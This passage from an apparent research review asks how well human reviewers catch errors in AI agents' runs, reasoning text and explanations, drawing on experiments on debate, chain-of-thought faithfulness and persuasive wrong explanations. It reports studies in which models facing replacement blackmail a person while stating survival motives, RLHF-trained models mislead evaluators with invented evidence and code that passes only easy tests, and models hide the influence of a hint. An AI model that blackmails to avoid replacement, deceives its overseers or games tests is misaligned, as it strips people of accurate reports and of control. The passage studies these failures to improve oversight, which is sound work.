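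One group saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw the words that supported it. A third group then read that another model disagreed and saw the words that model had highlighted. The fourth group saw words for and against the prediction, all chosen by the first model.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation, and their overall accuracy was not significantly lower. They also accepted significantly fewer than people who saw both kinds of evidence from a single model, so an actual disagreement may help people reject wrong predictions more than a balanced list from one source. Reingold and colleagues had expected a supporting explanation to make people accept more wrong predictions than no explanation, but it did not.

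Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that people judged the reviews better, since accuracy could stay the same while they became more or less willing to object. All 20 reviews came from the 10% of test cases on which the two models disagreed, so participants saw an objection every time. Because there were only two possible labels, the second model was wrong about the 12 reviews that the first had right. In ordinary use, a rare disagreement would be a warning to look more closely, but this experiment couldn't test how useful that warning is. Reingold and colleagues limit their claims to this one task.

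Later experiments suggest that the effect of disagreement depends on how people see it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a single dissenting AI among several advisers reduced the pressure on people to conform and led them to reconsider. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) instead showed people the two parts of one AI's advice, one based on an image and the other on a list of attributes. People did not override wrong advice more often when they saw that the parts conflicted. Visible agreement mainly made them more accepting, as they overrode wrong advice in 25.0% of cases instead of 37.5% and followed correct advice in 80.0% instead of 70.8%. An interface that displays agreement between an agent and its checker could have the same effect, especially if both can make the same mistake.

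In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates about COVID-19 with sessions in which a single AI argued for one answer. People judged the claims more accurately after debates. Among those with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence in their answers rose by 20.0% with a single AI and 9.9% with a debate.

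Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from one advocate. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but part of it may be due to chance, because the group started well below 50%. The final difference between the groups was nine percentage points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that debate leaves people more accurate than a single advocate does.

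After debates, people's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, unlike in the web-agent study with the combined interface. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of all judgments were correct. Of the roughly one quarter made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct.

In a debate, unlike in the two-sided text from the exam experiment, one debater always defends the correct answer and has to answer an opponent. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a source hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help otherwise. A debate about an agent's run could provide that advantage, since a second model could read the whole log and quote the line that gives the date as 15 March. However, these experiments used questions and claims, not agents' runs.

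## Reasoning text with planted errors

People in the exam experiment who read a model's raw reasoning judged the whole answer, so the results can't show which faults they noticed in the reasoning. In two experiments from 2025, researchers looked more closely at how people read such text. In one, they planted errors and asked people whether they saw any. In the other, they asked people which sentences had led the model to write a later one.

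### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people in the US one everyday scene each, as a picture with a short description. With it came step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the action was morally wrong. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers either left it clean or planted one of three errors. In the museum-ticket run, the errors would look like this:

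- **Omission:** the text skips a step that the conclusion depends on, such as comparing the date on the page with the date the user asked for.
- **Contradiction:** the text notes that Saturday has sold out and later puts Saturday's tickets in the basket.
- **Hallucination:** the text mentions a banner confirming 14 March that never appeared on the page.

The researchers varied the verdict separately, so that half matched the majority view recorded in the dataset and half opposed it. That made eight combinations, with about 100 people in each. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

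| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 | – |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 | 1.3 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 | 1.9 |
| Correct | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 | 1.8 |
| Incorrect | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 | – |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 | 1.5 |
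| Incorrect | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 | 1.4 |

The d′ values (sensitivity) follow from the published percentages, with an error report on clean reasoning as the false alarm.

People missed omissions more often than the other planted errors. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to find an omission, they have to think of something that isn't there. Reviewers of the workflow diagrams had the same trouble noticing a missing connection. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

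People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported far more in clean reasoning, 27% compared with 4% when the verdict was right. The wrong verdicts mainly lowered the threshold for objecting, by 0.8 to 1.0 on the c scale. The paper concludes that people examine reasoning less when they agree with the verdict, but this should lower their sensitivity to errors (d′) for those verdicts, and d′ was if anything higher. Some of the errors reported in clean reasoning may have been reasonable objections, since an argument that reaches a wrong verdict probably has a doubtful step somewhere. This would make d′ for the wrong verdicts look too low.

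A later version of the paper tests whether naming the errors helps, using AI judges instead of people. When asked the same general question as the human participants, the judges caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts (d′ of about 0.3). With definitions of the three errors, they caught 79% of omissions at the same false-alarm rate (d′ of about 1.6). When told to look especially for missing premises, they caught 90% but flagged half of the clean texts. A list of errors might help human reviewers too, though emphasizing one error could simply make reviewers more suspicious.

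Park and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common flaw in the reasoning of several commercial models. This finding is uncertain because an AI judge counted the flaws. In the later check, a judge whose instructions led it to wrongly flag 20% of clean texts flagged between 19% and 26% of texts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about the rate expected if that model made no such errors.

### Agreement, trust and noticing an error

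Across all participants, agreement with the verdict correlated with trust in the system (+0.82). Reporting an error correlated negatively with both trust (−0.45) and agreement (−0.29). People who trusted the system more tended to report fewer errors. Agreeing with a verdict might make people read less carefully, or finding an error might make them trust the system less. A third factor, such as a sceptical temperament or a strong opinion about the scene, might also affect all three answers.

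The researchers did not control who agreed or who noticed an error, so the correlations can't separate these explanations. Mixing correct and incorrect verdicts also inflates the largest correlation, between agreement and trust, because a wrong verdict lowers both. That correlation was 0.72 within the correct verdicts and 0.64 within the incorrect ones.

The conclusions are firmer for the factors the researchers controlled, because they assigned them randomly. When the reasoning was clean, changing a correct verdict to an incorrect one lowered trust by about 2.5 points. Planting an error in the reasoning behind a correct verdict lowered it by 0.7 to 1.4 points. People responded to bad reasoning, but they trusted a system with flawed reasoning and a correct verdict more than one with clean reasoning and an incorrect verdict.

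That ordering is reasonable when people can judge the verdict themselves, as most can with an everyday moral question. A reviewer of an agent's run often has no independent view of the right result and must rely more on the reasoning, so she might weigh verdict and reasoning differently.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Each text also came in one of three tones, with the same content. The confident version added words such as "definitely" and "clearly", and the hesitant one added "perhaps" and "might".

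| | Neutral | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error, correct verdict | 38.3% | 31.2% | 36.4% |
| Reported an error, incorrect verdict | 62.3% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Trust, correct verdict | 3.58 | 3.54 | 3.60 |
| Trust, incorrect verdict | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.67 |

Confident wording reduced error reports by about nine points on average. If a third of the participants saw each tone, the reduction is roughly twice its standard error, so the effect is probably real but might be small. Agreement and trust hardly changed. A company that used a trust questionnaire to test the wording of its agent's explanations would have missed the effect.

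The paper presents these percentages as detection rates, but they match the averages over all four kinds of reasoning, including texts with no planted errors. They therefore combine hits with false alarms, and confident wording may have made reviewers worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, less willing to object, or both.

Hesitant wording made almost no difference compared with neutral wording, although the paper's conclusion recommends hesitant wording. On these figures, designers would gain more by removing "clearly" and "without doubt" than by adding "perhaps".

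### Which sentence led to which

Park and colleagues' participants looked for errors in the text's claims. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether people can tell how one part of a reasoning text influenced another.

The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems. They set both models to always choose the most probable next word, so that the same text would always continue the same way. They then picked a target sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new targets from 0 to 10. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less to mean that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more to mean that it had not. They discarded cases rated in between.

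Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions built from these results. Each question showed the text up to the target, with four sentences marked. Only one of the four had changed the target when deleted. Participants had to pick that sentence, and as a hint they saw how the target would begin without it.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the marked sentences:

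- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. Deleting B didn't change the target, and the model still had the original problem, which also gives the distance. When C, a piece of filler, was deleted, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

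Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and neither taking longer nor having a scientific background was associated with better scores. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the right answer on only 40% of those questions.

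People scored 38% on DeepSeek's texts and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between questions. With about 25 questions per model, the gap between the models could partly reflect which sentences happened to come up, and a different set of 50 questions might also have changed the overall score by several points.

A careful reader could have worked out some of the questions. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most people chose an earlier sentence that said Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The sentence just before the target repeated that fact, so deleting the first mention had no effect, but deleting "Seattle has 20 sheep" did.

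The sheep problem also shows a limit of the method, which is that deleting one copy of a fact the model needs may have no effect if the text contains another. The test also measures the wording of the next sentence rather than the final answer, and James's total would presumably have been the same with or without the filler. The test is good evidence that people can't predict this local kind of influence, but weaker evidence that they can't tell what led a model to its conclusion.

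Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the conclusion. They had a model finish its text 50 times from each point and calculated, for every step:

advantage = chance of reaching the original answer after the step − chance of reaching it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check itself. The two checks look equally important in the text, but only the second affected the model's chance of success. The first was a general suspicion that it had misread the problem. The second, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

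The readers in this study were AI models, some trained to find the steps that mattered. In a small model's texts, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than ten points. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered when the text ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% did when it ended in a right one. Human inexperience therefore probably doesn't fully explain the arithmetic results, because the text seems to contain only part of the information.

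*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why with an analogy. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory is wiped every ten seconds and they may add only one word each time. They write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the calculations behind it. A visitor might mistake the board for a record of how the person solved the problem.

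### A stated motive that may not be the cause

The two experiments from 2025 concern different failures. One is missing a contradiction in the text, which more time, a list of errors or a second reader might have prevented. The other is believing that one sentence caused another. In that case the reader may be adding a connection that the text doesn't record, and rereading won't correct it.

The second failure is more serious for a reviewer who wants to know why an agent did something. Suppose the ticket agent's reasoning text includes the sentence "The user would rather go on Sunday than not at all." The reviewer might conclude that the agent bought the wrong tickets in a misguided attempt to help, and let it keep its access to the credit card. Mock jurors had to work out for themselves why Frank Johnson had a knife, but here the motive is already in the text, so a story is even easier to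 build.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested self-preservation as a motive for blackmail. In their simulated scenario, a model facing replacement can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. The reasoning texts that end in blackmail sometimes include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and a reader would naturally take self-preservation to be the cause.

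The researchers collected 20 such texts from each of four models. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite the text from that point 100 times, and they intervened again whenever the same idea came back later. This let them compare the models' behavior with and without the idea. Removing the statements about survival changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to the man, had a larger effect.

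Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. Their result doesn't prove that the models had no survival motive, because the threat of replacement remained in the instructions throughout and could have influenced a model that never mentioned it. A reviewer can therefore err by believing a motive because it appears in the text, or by ruling one out because it doesn't.

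The same paper shows how an unstated influence can work. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and chose 40 texts in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each text below the same question with the hint removed. The more of the text they pasted, the more often the model reached the professor's answer. Usually no single sentence was responsible, so a reviewer would have had no suspicious sentence to find. The hint had shifted many small choices, and the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often.

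Repeating the ticket agent's run would test its motive better than studying its text. The reviewer could run the task several times, telling the agent not to buy anything if Saturday had sold out. If it still bought Sunday tickets, a wish to give the user what she wanted would be a poor explanation for the purchase.

### When reasoning text is useful evidence

Many researchers treat reasoning text, also called chain of thought (CoT), as an account of how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges that assumption and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that used CoT also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the usual test of faithfulness is too strict. The test counts a text as unfaithful if the text omits a hint that affected the answer, although any short text has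 to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three: whether the text determines the answer, whether it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and whether changing the text would change the answer. The texts influenced by the professor's hint don't include everything that affected the answer. They do better on the third question, since pasting them elsewhere changed the model's answer.

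How much the model relied on its written reasoning also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict two models' answers from their internal activity as they wrote. On general-knowledge questions, the software could often identify the final answer near the start, while the text still read as if the model was deciding. On graduate-level science questions, the text matched the internal activity much more closely, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

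Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted sharply. This fits the earlier suggestion that hesitations in raw reasoning might help people recognise a doubtful answer. But the shifts did not reliably coincide with the hesitations, so a reader can take many second thoughts as a sign of real uncertainty without knowing which of them mattered.

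The strongest case for reading a model's reasoning text comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues that gave away the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without working through it in the text. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have neither shown those steps nor mentioned the clue.

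METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning text and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without (d′ of about 4.2). It did almost as well with simple clues, which models often used without mentioning them. Reasoning text can therefore reveal that a model used a clue even when the text isn't a faithful account of its reasoning.

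These results may be somewhat too favorable, because METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the prompt may have led them to discuss the clues more than they otherwise would. False alarms would also be a burden in practice. If one run in 100 used a forbidden clue, only about a fifth of the flagged runs would actually have used one. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the runs that passed would have used one.

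METR's detector only had to check whether a specified behaviour had happened. A reviewer who suspects an agent took a forbidden shortcut can use its reasoning text in the same way, then look in the action log for the step that would confirm the suspicion. The detector did not have to identify why a model had used the clue, and METR did not test whether people could match the detector's accuracy.

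## Wrong explanations that overturn correct judgments

A reviewer may correctly object to an agent's run, for example because the log shows a forbidden shortcut or a museum ticket has the wrong date, and then accept the run after reading the agent's explanation. This change is a reversal. It differs from overlooking a fault because the reviewer had already noticed enough to object.

### How to count reversals

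Suppose reviewers judge 100 faulty runs from the action logs, then read the agent's explanation of each run and judge it again. They flag 60 runs before reading the explanations and 45 afterwards. Here are two of the ways that could happen:

| | Reversals only | Reversals and new catches |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 45 | 35 |
| Flagged, then accepted (reversals) | 15 | 25 |
| Accepted, then flagged (new catches) | 0 | 10 |
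| Accepted both times | 40 | 30 |

If the left-hand column is right, reviewers would have done better without the explanations. If the right-hand column is right, they dropped 25 correct objections but also caught ten faults they had missed, perhaps because an odd excuse made them look again. The totals fit any number of dropped objections from 15 to 55, because reviewers could have caught up to 40 faulty runs they had first accepted.

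Researchers can tell these cases apart only if the same person judges the same run before and after seeing the explanation. Many experiments instead show one group the evidence alone and another group the evidence with an explanation. This design can detect the net loss of 15, but not how many people changed their minds.

A good test also needs a comparison group that judges every run twice without reading anything new, since people sometimes change their answers anyway. If that group drops 5 of its 60 correct objections, explanations account for only about 10 of the 15 reversals in the left-hand column. The test needs sound runs too, because dropping an objection to a sound run is a correction, and a few reversals might be acceptable if explanations also lead to many corrections.

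Reviewers who give a verdict before reading the explanation may want to stand by that verdict afterwards. A before-and-after experiment could therefore underestimate how easily a wrong explanation misleads reviewers who normally read it straight away.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found early evidence that people can judge claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. Their 80 participants each judged whether 20 factual claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a game in which players write statements that are hard to check. ChatGPT judged each claim and explained its verdict using ten Wikipedia passages. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

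| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read only the explanation were about as accurate overall as those who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Based on these figures, the explanation gives better overall accuracy than the passages when ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. That would be a poor reason to use explanations for reviewing agents, because the accuracy comes from claims the AI already got right.

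Each person saw only one format, so the experiment did not count reversals. The drop from 49% to 35% suggests a net loss of 14 correct judgments in every 100, and the number of reversals could be higher. The size of the loss is also uncertain. With 16 people per group, it is only about 1.7 times its standard error, though Si and colleagues call it significant. The 19-point gap between the explanation and the passages is better supported, at about 2.2 standard errors.

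Giving people the passages as well as the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages, though this difference could be due to chance. People with both took slightly longer than people with only the passages, so they don't seem to have skipped the passages. A reviewer who receives an agent's explanation together with its log is in a similar position.

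When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, a 2023 version of ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a Massachusetts town as his place of death and a cemetery in the Bronx as his burial place. If newer models contradict themselves less often, reviewers will have fewer of these clues.

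### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their answer. Some people saw only this label, while others also saw a reason for it.

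GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers gave it the wrong opening to produce deceptive explanations. They then selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations for each headline, so the experiment tested fairly polished examples. The table shows the estimated effects of wrong feedback on belief in news headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

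| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the label came with an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong labels more persuasive, but about 70% of the total effect came from the labels alone. If reviewers of agents respond the same way, removing an agent's explanation but keeping its claim of success would leave much of the problem in place.

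Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the limits of the scale, because an honest explanation has less room to change a rating that is already nearly right. For example, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

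A person's rating can shift without reversing their judgment. Someone who moves from 1.5 to 2.5 on a false headline believes it more but still thinks it is probably false, while someone who moves from 2.7 to 3.3 changes less but goes from disbelief to belief. The published results give average shifts, although researchers could count reversals from each person's two ratings. For the second rating, the slider started at the person's first answer, which may have discouraged changes.

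The explanations worked differently depending on whether they were logically valid. An explanation is valid if its verdict must be true whenever the reasons are true. The museum-ticket agent could defend its purchase in either way:

- **Valid but false:** "The museum accepts Sunday tickets on Saturday as well, so these tickets meet your request."
- **Invalid:** "I bought the tickets on the museum's official site, so they are for the right day."

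People believed false headlines significantly less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, invalid explanations were no less effective than valid ones at lowering belief. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise bad arguments. This might help a reviewer reject the official-site excuse, but the reviewer would have to look up the museum's policy to discover that the agent's claim about it was false.

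Scores on a test of reflective thinking had no significant effect on how much the wrong explanations swayed people. People who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, but because they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, the explanation itself may have made them feel they knew the subject.

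### Reversals among AI judges

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent experiment on AI judges, comes closer to measuring how often explanations overturn correct judgments. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 29.7% of those shown with a plain justification. With the justification, they also rejected fewer correct answers, so they were more reluctant to reject answers in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′).

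The models accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when the same answers came with a plausible explanation. They accepted only 10% when the added text was generic and gave no support for the answer. The 10% is an estimate of how often the models change their verdicts for other reasons. Two of the 14 models rejected wrong answers more often when they saw explanations. The experiment doesn't show how often people would reverse their verdicts.

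### Arguments trained to win approval

The models that wrote the explanations in these experiments had no chance to learn which arguments the participants found convincing. But developers often train models on people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was trained in a similar way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of this model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from a public chatbot website. In the other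 task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

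Training barely increased how often the models answered correctly. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the published error rates would imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. The evaluators had therefore become less ready to object and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The figures for accepted errors cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two possible answers, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. This makes the result unusually relevant to explanations, although no evaluator saw a question twice and the study did not count reversed judgments.

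Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about scientific publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of them.

The programming model learned to pass simple tests because the researchers had rewarded it for passing the two easiest ones. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. As in the later study of silent defects, passing a few basic checks reassured people about faulty code.

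Later work has cast serious doubt on Wen and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLHF produces these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

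The criticism is about how the models came to write persuasive arguments and deceptive-looking programs, so the evaluators' reactions to those outputs are still informative. They show that people can accept the same wrong answer much more often when it comes with a different argument. But the study is no longer good evidence that standard training makes models argue this way.

Two newer studies support parts of the original concern, though neither repeats the human test. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. This suggests that satisfaction ratings can improve while a model's language becomes more misleading.

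*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to persuade a judge in a courtroom game based on historical cases. As training went on, the model's fabricated claims became more obvious, yet the model became worse at recognising them as fabrications. A judge who compared the arguments with the evidence on record would therefore have had a good chance of catching them. Few developers would train a model purely to persuade, but the result shows why it is risky to train an agent on its success at satisfying reviewers.

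### Explanations that help people catch errors

Explanations can also help people object when they should. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

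Explanations made participants more likely to follow both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made them less likely to follow incorrect answers and more likely to follow correct ones, though this increase was smaller than with explanations. Participants were also more confident in their own answers when they saw explanations or sources.

The benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that even random citations increased trust, because the experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether people followed answers that were right or wrong, while Ding and colleagues measured trust among people who rarely opened the citations. A source can help people who open it and still make an answer look more trustworthy to people who never do.

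People were also less likely to follow a wrong answer when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. This fits the reasons Si and colleagues' participants gave for rejecting ChatGPT's explanations. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers had not introduced the inconsistencies deliberately. Those three questions may have been unusual in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

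In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when people consult the evidence behind an explanation. Non-experts checked claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and could easily open the evidence. They relied on it in every condition. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

This is a sensible way to save time if wrong explanations usually look wrong. It works less well when a wrong answer comes with a fluent, consistent explanation, because nothing in the text prompts the reader to open the evidence. For example, the ticket agent's claim to have "confirmed that the date matched your request" has no visible flaw. Participants in the study also tried to judge how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had hidden the sources' identities. A label showing whether software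 or the agent wrote each record would give reviewers of agents part of that information.

The effort needed to check an answer also affects whether people follow wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they expect to gain. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how often they followed wrong advice. Explanations reduced this overreliance in some conditions.

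The same reasoning applies to an agent's run. Suppose a reviewer expects one run in ten to be faulty, and a missed fault would take her an hour to repair. A thorough check saves her six minutes per run on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes ten. If the explanation links to the line in the museum's confirmation email that gives the date, she can check that line in a few seconds. A bare claim that the date is correct doesn't make checking any faster, and it may lower her estimate of the chance of a fault. A maze is an easy case, however, because the person can see everything needed to check the answer.

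The medium can also affect how useful an explanation is. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) assigned 75 people to each of seven conditions. Each person accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of which were wrong. They could earn 15 cents by accepting a correct answer and lose 15 cents by accepting a wrong one.

When a voice read everything aloud, people judged answers most accurately if the explanation was a single sentence from Wikipedia. On screen, a full paragraph worked better than a sentence, and people judged answers significantly more accurately when they read the paragraph than when they heard it. Unlike listeners, who have to keep up with the voice, readers can go back over a passage. But the explanations sometimes misled people into accepting wrong answers. Because the explanations came from Wikipedia,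 the results may not apply to an agent's account of its own actions.

### Recording a verdict before reading the explanation

Reviewers may be less likely to abandon a correct objection if they record a verdict before seeing the AI's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before following an AI. They call all three designs cognitive forcing functions.

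The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in about three-quarters of the meals. In two standard designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a warning when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs delayed the AI's help in different ways:

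- **Verdict first:** people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their choice.
- **On request:** people saw the AI's help only if they clicked a button.
- **Waiting:** people waited 30 seconds for the AI's help.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the standard designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The next table shows how often they found the right ingredient. The figures for meals where the AI was right are approximations calculated from the published averages.

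| | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. They also reduced accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, because people didn't follow some of its good advice. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged because the gains on a quarter of the meals offset the losses on the rest.

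On these figures, the forcing designs improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If one agent run in ten were faulty, reviewers would make fewer correct judgments in total with these designs. The designs would still be worthwhile at that rate if missing a fault mattered more than about 2.4 times as much as rejecting a sound run. This is a rough guide at best, because choosing an ingredient from a list of ten differs from accepting or rejecting a run, and the five-point loss is an estimate.

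The evidence for having people record a verdict before seeing the AI's advice is weaker than the combined result suggests. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but they published averages only for the three combined. The verdict-first design recorded people's answers before and after the AI's advice, so it could have been used to count reversals, but the published results give only final performance.

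More recent experiments show that giving an early verdict does not fully protect reviewers from being swayed by an AI's explanation. Danry and colleagues' participants rated every headline before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong explanations still moved their ratings. In Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment, participants playing hiring managers also decided alone first, but those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often afterwards. Everyone in both experiments gave an early answer, so neither experiment measured how much doing so helped. Cai and colleagues similarly asked AI judges to solve the problem themselves before judging the answer, which had limited and inconsistent effects.

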